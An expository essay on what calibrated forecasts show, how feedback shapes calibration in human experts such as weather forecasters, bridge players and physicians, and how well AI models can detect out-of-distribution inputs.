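If someone who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated, a calibrated record doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything. Foster and Vohra's survey illustrates this with weather that alternates between dry and rainy days. The table adds the scores of three forecasters to this example.

| Forecaster | Forecast on dry days | Forecast on rainy days | ECE | Brier score |
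|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The first two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second has noticed the pattern. The third is miscalibrated but far more useful than the first.

A stricter examiner could expose the first forecaster by checking the days after rain separately. But an ignorant forecaster can prepare for that check too, and even for an endless list of such checks. The survey also describes a more general result by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and would very probably pass someone who knew the true probabilities, then some random strategy passes it just as reliably with no knowledge of the weather.

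The result applies only to tests of a single forecaster. Tests that compare two can identify the informed one if one of them knows the true probabilities. The ignorant strategy can also be too hard to compute. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by being able to factor large numbers, which probably no efficient conventional algorithm can do. So the theorem gives no reason to suspect that a forecaster with a good Brier score is bluffing, but it does show that calibration alone is weak evidence of understanding. The survey describes calibration as a guarantee about looking back. At some distant point, the forecasts will have matched the outcomes so far, but they may not match later ones.

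Calibration is useful even without expertise, because other people can use the forecasts without reinterpreting them. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was miscalibrated, so the staff had learned to buy more than it suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the staff dropped the habit. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove the benefit more generally. If someone acts on calibrated forecasts as if they were the true probabilities, no other action in response to any given forecast would have done noticeably better in the long run.

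### When outcomes never come back

Both Dawid's theorem and the randomised method use the outcome of every past forecast. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without those outcomes, a coherent forecaster can expect to be calibrated on exchangeable events only if the forecaster regards them all as independent of one another. Events are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to the forecaster's probabilities.

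For example, suppose a historian makes ten predictions from a theory that has a 70% chance of being right. All ten are true if the theory is right and false if it is wrong. The coherent forecast for each is 70%, yet the historian knows in advance that these forecasts will be miscalibrated, by 30 points if the theory is right and by 70 if it is wrong. With feedback, the first outcome would show whether the theory is right, and the historian could correctly forecast the other nine at 100% or 0%. Without feedback, all ten errors are in the same direction, so making more predictions from the theory wouldn't cancel them out.

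Without feedback, the randomised method loses its guarantee altogether. Suppose a forecaster answers questions in two categories but never learns any outcomes in the second. Forecasts in the second category can depend on the wording of the questions, general knowledge and the record in the first category, but they would be the same whatever the hidden outcomes were.

Let the average forecast in the hidden category be p. If every outcome there is 0, each forecast is too high by its full value, and the ECE is p. If every outcome is 1, the ECE is 1 − p. The forecaster can't tell these cases apart, so the worst-case error is

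max(p, 1 − p) ≥ 1/2

Without feedback, an average forecast of 70% would be off by 70 points if it never rained. The safest choice is to forecast 50% every time, which is off by exactly 50 points whether it rains every day or never. Randomising doesn't help, because the draws can't depend on the hidden outcomes either. With feedback, Foster and Hart's method would handle both cases easily. If it rained every day, the method would try each of its 11 forecasts once and then always give 100%.

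This is a worst case. In real domains, such as research strategy, outcomes usually aren't arranged to make forecasts wrong. A forecaster may also know a lot about a category without having seen any outcomes in it. If they know the true rate is between 60% and 80%, a constant forecast of 70% can't be off by more than 10 points. So the forecaster may be well calibrated in the hidden category, but the only grounds for believing this are knowledge or assumptions about how that category works, because someone with a perfect record in the other category could still be off by 50 points or more in this one.

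Looking up a few outcomes at random can restore some of the guarantee. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) adapts a method of this kind to conformal prediction, in which a system gives a set of possible answers that should include the right one a chosen share of the time. The method weights each outcome it looks up to make up for those it skipped, so if it looks up one in ten, each counts ten times. The personnel manager can't do this with outcomes from hired candidates alone, because the test scores decided who was hired.

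### How much a few outcomes show

Even honest, randomly chosen feedback says little when there isn't much of it. If a forecaster has given 70% to n independent events and the true rate is also 70%, the observed share will be within

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

of the true rate about 95% of the time. This is the usual margin of error in opinion polls.

| Outcomes at 70% | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40 points |
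| 20 | 20 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

The formula is only rough for five outcomes, since 70% plus 40 points is more than 100%, but an exact calculation also shows that five outcomes are weak evidence of calibration. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true 40% of the time would still see at least three out of five come true about 32% of the time. The margins also apply to only one level of confidence in one category, so a forecaster who uses ten levels equally often needs about 1,000 outcomes in a category to have 100 at each level.

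Outcomes that tend to go together provide even less information. The historian's ten predictions amount to a single observation. Even if each pair of outcomes has a correlation of just 0.1, 100 outcomes are only about as informative as nine independent ones, and the margin grows from 9 points to about 30.

Calibration takes even longer when outcomes are delayed. If the research director approves five ten-year strategies a year, each with a 70% forecast, the first outcomes arrive after ten years. The hundredth arrives after about thirty, and even then the director would know the true success rate only to within about 9 percentage points, assuming the strategies succeed or fail independently.

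## Where human experts are calibrated and where they are not

The research director needs about thirty years to collect a hundred outcomes, while a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day collects a hundred in just over three months. If frequent, prompt and clear feedback makes people calibrated, weather forecasters should be calibrated.

### Weather forecasters

*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports an experiment at the Denver office of the US National Weather Service. Between August 1972 and March 1973, four experienced forecasters predicted high and low temperatures during their normal shifts. Two of them gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature, and a wider range for 75%. To build these ranges, a forecaster first named a temperature that the actual one was equally likely to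 be above or below, then divided the possibilities on each side into equally likely parts in the same way. The table shows where the temperature fell in their 132 forecasts.

| Actual temperature | 50% range: expected | 50% range: observed | 75% range: expected | 75% range: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the range | 25% | 26% | 12.5% | 11% |
| Inside the range | 50% | 45% | 75% | 73% |
| Above the range | 25% | 29% | 12.5% | 16% |

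With 132 independent forecasts, the margin of error is about 9 points for the 50% ranges and 7 for the 75% ranges. The forecasters may therefore have been slightly overconfident, but the results rule out a large error.

The task was also partly new to them. The Weather Service had issued rain probabilities since 1965, but its temperature forecasts came without probabilities. The Denver forecasters prepared with a meeting with the researchers, written instructions and some practice forecasts, so with modest preparation their calibration seems to have survived a change of format within a subject they knew well. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed experiments and routine forecasts from across the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both. ("Reliable" is the meteorologists'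 word for calibrated.)

### Bridge players

In contract bridge, feedback arrives within minutes. The players first hold an auction, which ends with one of them, the declarer, committing to win at least a certain number of tricks. The play that follows shows whether the declarer makes this contract.

In *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*, Keren (1987) asked 16 expert and 28 amateur players for the probability that each contract would be made. Contracts that the experts rated certain never failed, while 22% of those that the amateurs rated certain did.

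Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated Keren's study with amateurs only, collecting 2,318 predictions from 190 players at four tournaments in Warsaw. After each auction, before play began, the players wrote down the probability that the contract would succeed. About 25% of the contracts they rated certain or nearly certain failed, close to Keren's figure, and about 40% of those they rated impossible or very unlikely succeeded.

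Wishful thinking doesn't seem to be the cause, because declarers and their opponents gave similar probabilities. At two of the tournaments, the researchers offered to pay players based on their Brier scores, but this made no difference. The incentive was weak, though, since they paid only three randomly chosen players per tournament, at most 200 zlotys (about €46) each.

These amateurs see the result of every contract they play, so prompt, clear and complete feedback isn't enough to make someone calibrated. Experts may be better calibrated because they have usually played many more deals, or because people with good judgement are more likely to become experts. Comparing experts with amateurs can't separate these explanations.

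How players use the feedback may matter too. Krawczyk and Wilamowski point out that bridge players rarely put an explicit probability on a contract. A player who thinks "this should be fine" and then fails to make the contract has no record of a 95% forecast that went wrong. Weather forecasters write down their probabilities, so they can compare them with what happened.

### Physicians and pneumonia

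Physicians get less complete feedback. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted 2009), studied physicians at an outpatient clinic who were treating patients with possible pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but their estimates still contained information about the patients, because the physicians were sensitive to which symptoms were more informative and appeared to use the base rate correctly.

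Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* also found that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray and to diagnose pneumonia when they estimated a higher probability of the disease. Most seemed to act as if the patient had pneumonia once their estimate passed some threshold, but the threshold varied greatly among physicians.

Practitioners outside that clinic also overestimate disease. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* reports a later survey in which practitioners read a description of a patient and estimated the chance of disease. After a positive chest X-ray, attending physicians put the chance of pneumonia at 95%, while estimates in the research literature range from 46% to 65%. After a negative X-ray, they put it at 50%, compared with 10% to 19% in the literature. Residents and nurse practitioners were further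 off. The survey is weaker evidence about calibration in practice because it compared these answers with published rates rather than with the outcomes of real patients.

Part of the difficulty is selective feedback, meaning that physicians' own decisions determine which outcomes they see. Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981), in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, found that physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for every patient who had it.

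For example, suppose 100 patients with pneumonia visit a clinic, and half of them have a fever. A physician who thinks fever is the main sign orders X-rays for 90% of the patients with a fever and 10% of the others. If the X-rays detect pneumonia in every patient who gets one, the physician diagnoses 45 patients with a fever and 5 without. The other 45 patients without a fever are never recorded as cases, so 90% of the pneumonia patients the physician knows about have a fever, which seems to confirm the original belief.

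The clinic's data fitted this pattern. The physicians preferred signs associated with pneumonia among the patients they had X-rayed, even though other signs associated with it among all the patients were better predictors.

Selective feedback explains poor choices of evidence better than it explains overestimation. Physicians who order an X-ray after a high estimate will find out if the estimate was wrong, but they may not find out if they give a low estimate and send the patient home. This should correct high estimates more than low ones, yet the estimates were too high.

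Physicians may overstate the probability of pneumonia partly to be safe, since missing a case usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* (2008) examined this idea using physicians' forecasts of how long patients would survive. The physicians did treat errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other, but even their underlying beliefs about survival were poorly calibrated, so caution in reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

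### Does calibration carry over to other subjects?

Weather forecasters' good calibration may be specific to weather rather than a general skill at judging their own uncertainty. In the bridge paper, Keren reports a 1985 study in which meteorologists were no better calibrated than students on general-knowledge questions. One finding of no difference is weak evidence, but studies of training also suggest that transfer is limited.

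Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give better probabilities and tested them on other tasks. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment, with only three training sessions, produced the same pattern. They also found that about a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training. Keren describes the transfer in this study as very little if any, which is harsher than their summary.

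*Components of probability judgment accuracy* compares the same people on two tasks, answering general-knowledge questions and predicting the winners of basketball games. They were more accurate on general knowledge, but also more overconfident and less well calibrated. Each person's results were somewhat consistent across the two tasks, so something carries over, perhaps a habit of giving high or low probabilities.

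Keren explains the difference between bridge and general knowledge by arguing that feedback helps only when the items are related, so that one case informs the next. Every bridge deal uses the same 52 cards and the same rules. A player who sees a kind of contract fail more often than expected can lower their confidence the next time it comes up. General-knowledge questions have much less in common. Learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't help anyone judge whether they know the boiling point of alcohol.

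Unrelated questions can still teach people that they tend to be too confident. This may be most of what calibration training teaches, which would explain why the benefit carries over at all. But because of the hard-easy effect, lowering every probability by the same amount will often be the wrong correction when the questions become easier or harder.

Experience with one task helps with a related task only if people recognise the connection, and experts sometimes miss it. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) studied how basketball writers, commentators and executives at the sports network ESPN predicted playoff series, which go to the first team to win four games. The experts gave the home team's chance of winning each of the seven possible games, and its chance of winning the series. The researchers compared the stated series probability with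 the one implied by the seven game probabilities. The median gap was 5 percentage points for the experts and 10 for readers of a basketball blog.

Months later, the same experts read descriptions of seven jars, each containing 100 black and red marbles. They estimated the chance that at least four marbles would be black if one were drawn from each jar. The proportions came from their own basketball predictions, so the mathematics was the same, but their average inconsistency doubled. In a final set, every jar had 95 black marbles. Most of the experts put the chance of drawing at least four black marbles at 95%, but the correct answer is over 99.98%.

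This experiment measured whether the experts' probabilities agreed with one another, not whether they matched outcomes, so it is only indirect evidence about calibration. Besides subject, the two tasks also differed in that the experts produced the game probabilities themselves but only read the marble proportions. Green and colleagues conclude that the experts relied on rules of thumb tied to basketball, and that a shared mathematical structure was not enough for them to use those rules on the marble task.

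### Learning settings and target settings

Hogarth and colleagues describe such mismatches in general terms by distinguishing the learning setting, where someone acquires information, from the target setting, where they use it. They identify six ways the two settings can match or fail to match, and illustrate them with a personnel manager who selects applicants by a test score.

| Case | Learning setting compared with target setting | Hiring example |
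|---|---|---|
| A | Identical | The test predicts job performance perfectly |
| B | The same, apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly |
| C | Covers only part of the target | The manager sees performance only for applicants who scored above 10 |
| D | Covers more than the target | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know |
| E | Partly overlaps with the target | New employees get special help, such as excellent mentors, that raises their performance |
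| F | Has nothing in common with the target | The manager judges applicants by their appearance, which has no relation to performance |

Cases A and B are kind environments, and the other four are wicked. By this scheme, everyday weather forecasting and bridge belong in B, and the pneumonia clinic belongs in C. Meteorologists answering general-knowledge questions are in a situation close to F.

In case B, a poor test may cause many random errors, but more hires will show the manager how poor it is. More hires of the same kind don't help with the systematic mismatch in case C. Suppose 100 of 200 applicants pass the test and get jobs, and 80 of them do well. The manager's 80% confidence in the next successful applicant is about right. The manager also believes that only 30% of the rejected applicants would have done well, but would see the same 80 successes if the true figure were 75%. In that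 case, the manager would be wrong by 45 points about half the applicants, and the test would be nearly useless.

Selective feedback also corrects errors unevenly. A manager who is too optimistic about an applicant hires them and learns of the mistake from their performance, while one who is too pessimistic rejects the applicant and never finds out. Hogarth and colleagues describe a similar pattern, the hot stove effect, in which managers drop a new process after early bad results and so never learn whether it would have improved.

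Hogarth and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the missing cases because they assume by default that the two settings match. This assumption is easy to make and often works well enough when a decision needs only a rough direction. Even someone who knows that outcomes are missing may have no good way to correct for them. The manager could guess how the rejected applicants would have performed, but couldn't use the personnel files to check the guess.

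The framework identifies possible sources of error but doesn't predict how large the error will be. Hogarth and colleagues note that a kind environment with a lot of noise can allow worse predictions than a mildly wicked one. Anyone using the framework also has to know enough about the target setting to choose the right case. In case D, for example, the manager's problem is that they don't know the applicants have changed.

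### When experts can trust their intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts who use it successfully, such as fire commanders. After several years of comparing their views, Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition:

1. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next.
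2. The person must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Klein's colleagues studied nurses who could detect serious infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but interviews about particular cases uncovered the signs they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

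Share prices fail the first condition. If public information reliably predicted a rise, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein say that long-range political forecasting also fails this condition, and highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. But an environment can have valid cues and still be uncertain. Good poker players, for example, can learn to recognise favourable bets even though they lose many hands.

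These are conditions for accuracy, which is separate from calibration. Someone who can't predict share prices could still be calibrated by giving modest probabilities, like Foster and Vohra's forecaster who knows nothing about the weather. But Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than on how good it is. A few weak clues that point the same way can make someone very sure.

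Like the amateur bridge players, Kahneman once had feedback that failed to correct his confidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he watched candidates for officer training in field tests, interviewed them, and felt certain that he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as confident in his individual judgements.

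Kahneman and Klein also observe that professionals are usually skilled in only some of their tasks, a pattern they call fractionated expertise. They cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau that listed nurses, physicians and auditors under both good and poor expert performance. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid customer bills and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and ordinary rain or snow more successfully than hail.

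Kahneman and Klein differ over which experts matter most here. Klein focuses on experts who do the same task throughout their careers but sometimes meet an unfamiliar situation. A good physician, for example, may notice that a patient's symptoms don't fit any known pattern and deliberately search for the cause. Klein adds that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically decline questions outside their field. They get clear feedback and face direct consequences for mistakes, and they know that others are better qualified to answer.

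Kahneman is more concerned with professionals who use familiar knowledge for a different purpose. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst gets ample feedback on short-term judgements, which builds confidence, but feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" and does little to reduce it.

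The two views are compatible, and Kahneman and Klein say they found no reason to disagree about overconfidence itself. Klein's observation also limits what Keren's result for meteorologists can show, because a test that requires a probability for every question can't measure the skill of declining to answer. A meteorologist who gives poor probabilities about history might never make such judgments at work.

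But that skill depends on noticing that something is unusual. Kahneman and Klein think that experts can be good at detecting anomalies in a situation, but that people in general are poor at detecting where their own judgements come from. An analyst asked to predict a familiar company's share price in ten years may see nothing unusual in the question, because the analyst has successfully judged the same company, managers and accounts many times. The only difference is the lack of outcomes against which to check ten-year forecasts.

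## Whether a model can recognise unfamiliar inputs

Klein's good physician notices when a patient's symptoms are unusual, and researchers in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection try to build a similar warning into AI models. An OOD detector scores each input and flags it as unfamiliar if the score is below a threshold. Developers can then lower the model's confidence on flagged inputs or send those inputs to a person.

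Most research on recognising unfamiliar inputs concerns inputs from classes the model never learned, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). A classifier of cats and dogs, for example, has no correct label for a photograph of an airplane. The survey also defines unfamiliar inputs more broadly, as those "to which the model cannot or does not want to generalize".

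Researchers commonly use two measures, AUROC and the miss rate. AUROC here measures how well the scores separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. A detector that scored inputs at random would have a miss rate of 95%.

### Scores from outputs and from internal features

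The simplest detectors use the probabilities p₁, p₂, … that a classifier gives to its classes. One score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence in its answer. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

maximum softmax probability = maxₖ pₖ

entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

A low maximum or a high entropy counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. The table shows two inputs to a classifier with three classes.

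| Input | Airplane | Cat | Truck | Maximum | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 1% | 97% | 2% | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Unclear shape | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.40 | 1.09 |

Other detectors look inside the network, which turns each input into a list of numbers called features before it chooses a class. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features are from the centre of the nearest class, relative to how much familiar features normally vary:

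d²(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the list of features, μ_c is its average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose a class is centred at zero and has two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input at (3, 0) has d² = (3/2)² = 2.25, while one at (0, 2) has d² = (2/0.5)² = 16. The second input is closer to the centre in ordinary distance, but it is more unusual because familiar inputs vary much less in that direction.

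The adjustment can make a large difference. In *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), Mahalanobis distance separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance.

### What these scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that output scores and feature scores both measure the wrong thing. Output scores show whether the model is unsure which of its known classes to choose, and feature scores show whether an input produces unusual features. An input can come from a different distribution without making the model unsure or producing unusual features.

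In one test, researchers trained a classifier on images of airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but when the Mahalanobis distance was used to tell images of dogs from the familiar classes, its AUROC was only 0.537, barely better than chance. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Whatever distinguishes cats from airplanes and trucks probably distinguishes dogs from them too, and the training did not require the network to learn how cats and dogs differ. In another test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

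Familiar inputs can also look unfamiliar because a model may be unsure about them. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. Models are rightly unsure about these photographs, and output scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, the maximum softmax probability had an average miss rate of 66.5%.

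Li and colleagues found the same weakness in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Using its output scores to detect unfamiliar inputs missed about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from Wikipedia questions. The first figure is no better than chance, but the caption pairs pose the same task as the training data, so high confidence on them may have been justified.

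In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models on medical records to predict deaths in intensive care, leaving certain groups of patients out of the training data. Newborns were the only group that could be reliably identified from the models' uncertainty. When the researchers multiplied one measurement by up to 10,000, most models became more confident. This can easily happen in a model that adds up weighted measurements, because one enormous value pushes the total, and therefore the confidence, to an extreme. Simple models of the input data itself were much better at detecting these corrupted values.

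### What the oracle experiments found

A detector can fail because the model's features lack the necessary information or because its score doesn't capture that information well. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which real detectors don't get. Even the oracle confused some ImageNet photographs with photographs of new classes. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might extract more information from the same features.

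A second experiment kept the Mahalanobis distance but used the unfamiliar examples to choose which feature-space directions to include. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for detecting one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others. The models' features often contained the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but finding it required examples of those inputs.

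*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap in 19 settings across images, documents and text. Classifiers given labelled examples of the new class reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without them did worse. The size of the gap varied greatly. On four types of document, the detectors scored 0.82 to 0.94 and the classifiers 0.96 to 0.99. On newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors scored 0.51 to 0.60 and the classifier 0.88.

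In Balachandran's study, a detector first scored 0.326, far below chance, on office memos that the test labelled as unfamiliar. The labels were wrong because the model had trained on memos, which the detector correctly classified as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911.

### Larger models, ensembles and known outliers

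Scale helps models recognise unfamiliar inputs. In Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the miss rate for new classes fell from 83% for a small network to 56% for a very large one trained on internet-scale data. But even the oracle had an error of over 5% with the large model's features. Some of the gains from broader training may come from making the test easier, since detection improved sharply for models whose earlier training had included the collection that supplied the "new" classes.

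An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task, and disagreement between them can be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. With enough training data the models come to agree, so this signal fades even though unfamiliar inputs are just as common. Li and colleagues showed this using a statistical approximation to uncertainty in a network's last layer, where detection got worse as the training data grew. They didn't show that ensembles are useless with ordinary amounts of data.

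In outlier exposure, developers add unfamiliar examples to the training data and train the model to be unsure about them. The method improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which looked little like the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar objects, such as blurred or noisy photographs. Training a model to be unsure about unusual images may make it worse at handling unusual images of familiar things.

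Adding a "none of these" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice.

A further option is to model the familiar inputs directly and flag those with a low probability. Li and colleagues explain the problem with an example of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the photographs show dogs, the average dog breed is a hundred times rarer than the average cat breed, but a dog isn't therefore unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, what matters is a comparison:

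odds that x is unfamiliar = [p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)] × [share unfamiliar / share familiar]

Training data from the familiar distribution provide only p(x | familiar).

### When detection can be learned

A detector that learns from familiar examples alone can succeed only under certain conditions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated these conditions in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their detector must classify familiar inputs correctly and flag all others. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the detector's error approaches the lowest error that its permitted rules can achieve. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

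Let R_in(h) be the error of a rule h on familiar inputs, R_out(h) its error on unfamiliar ones, and α the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if, for every α,

min_h [(1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)] = (1 − α) min_h R_in(h) + α min_h R_out(h)

The right-hand side allows one rule for familiar inputs and another for unfamiliar ones. The two sides are equal only if a single rule can do as well on each kind of input as the separate rule for that kind.

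The condition can fail when the distributions overlap. Suppose one kind of input makes up 20% of familiar inputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and all other inputs are easy to separate. The right-hand side is zero, because a rule that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs and a rule that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar ones. But a single detector must either accept the shared kind, and miss 30% of unfamiliar inputs, or flag it, and wrongly reject 20% of familiar ones.

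| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Error if it flags the shared kind | Error if it accepts the shared kind |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 20% = 10% | 0.5 × 30% = 15% |
| 10% | 0.9 × 20% = 18% | 0.1 × 30% = 3% |

Neither choice is perfect in either row, and the better choice depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The training data are the same in both rows, so the detector can't learn which choice to make. Fang and colleagues prove that if the distributions are unrestricted, detection isn't learnable with any set of rules that offers a real choice. They prove a similar result for AUROC.

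Even when the two distributions don't overlap, a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and an input that falls in a gap could come from either distribution. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs for every non-overlapping pair of distributions, even if it can use any decision rule and any number of training examples. They also identify further assumptions that make detection possible.

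| Assumption | Can a detector eventually succeed? | Can developers know in advance how many examples are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not always | Not always |
| A gap of at least a known size | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no holes or dents) | Not always | Not always |
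| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | Not always |

If a gap wider than some distance τ separates every unfamiliar input from every familiar one, the detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough training examples, it accepts nearly all familiar ones. But the developer has to know τ, which depends on unfamiliar inputs they haven't seen. There may also be no gap, as with dogs and cats in the features of the classifier that had never seen dogs.

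These theorems are about guarantees across whole collections of distributions, so they don't rule out a detector that works well on a particular task. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data often have helpful properties of this kind. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Detection with unlabelled data from the target

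Developers don't always have to guess what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Once a model is in use, they can collect the inputs it receives, even if nobody knows the right answers. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use such a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a method called SAL (Separate And Learn):

1. Train a classifier on labelled familiar data.
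2. For each unlabelled input, treat the classifier's own prediction as correct and calculate how training on it would change the classifier's parameters. Subtract the average change for the familiar data.
3. Find the direction in which these changes are largest overall, and select the inputs with an unusually large change in that direction as candidate outliers.
4. Train a second classifier to separate the labelled familiar data from the candidates.

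Du and colleagues tested SAL on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with unfamiliar images from five other sources. A tenth of the unlabelled images were unfamiliar. The table gives averages over the five sources.

| Detector | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.9% | 0.756 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.6% | 0.820 |
| SAL | 1.9% | 0.995 |

The final detector can work well even when the selection in step 3 is quite rough. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of textures, the selection missed 30% of them and wrongly included 3.7% of the familiar images. At those rates, 1,000 unlabelled images, 100 of them textures, would yield 70 real outliers and about 33 false ones. The final detector still missed only 5.7% of the textures.

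Du and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, SAL's error is close to that of the best detector of its type. The proof requires large samples of labelled and unlabelled data, a classifier that can achieve low error on familiar inputs, and a mixture that differs enough from the familiar data. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the mixture provides evidence about p(x | unfamiliar).

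In the tests above, the unfamiliar images in the unlabelled mixture came from the same source as those used for testing. For example, the detector tested on house numbers had learned from a mixture that contained them. The near-perfect results apply to kinds of input that have already arrived in large numbers, and are little evidence of how well the detector would recognise the first example of a new kind. SAL also doesn't show whether the model's answers are right, and estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs requires further assumptions.

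### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so it is easy to define a new class. Language models learn from so much of the web that, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has become blurry. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a clear example of an unfamiliar input, a cooking recipe given to a model trained to summarise news articles. But recipes are ordinary inputs for a general-purpose assistant.

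One solution is to define familiarity by a chosen collection of texts. Ganguly and colleagues used about 40,000 safe prompts to build a detector that flags anything sufficiently different. When they set it to catch 95% of the offensive texts in one benchmark, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. This comparison may make the detector look better than it is, because the offensive texts were tweets and the safe ones were mostly instructions to an assistant, so the detector could have relied partly on the difference in style. Still, it worked well on many other benchmarks, including some in other languages, after training only on English text.

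Another approach, described in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is to fine-tune a general language model on familiar text and use the difference between the original and fine-tuned versions to detect unfamiliar text. The general model stands in for p(x | unfamiliar) in Bayes' rule. Ganguly and colleagues point out that this assumes the general model covers every kind of anomaly.

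Familiarity can also mean that a particular text was in the training data. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) detects such texts by calculating how training on them would change the model. The changes are sparser and more concentrated for texts the model was already trained on. This method identifies familiar passages, but a question in a new passage can still be very easy.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied unfamiliar text under more controlled conditions in *At the Edge of Understanding*. They trained a small language model on simple stories without typos, then used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's internal state as a combination of features, ideally only a few at a time. When every word in a story contained a typo, the autoencoder used nearly 30% more features.

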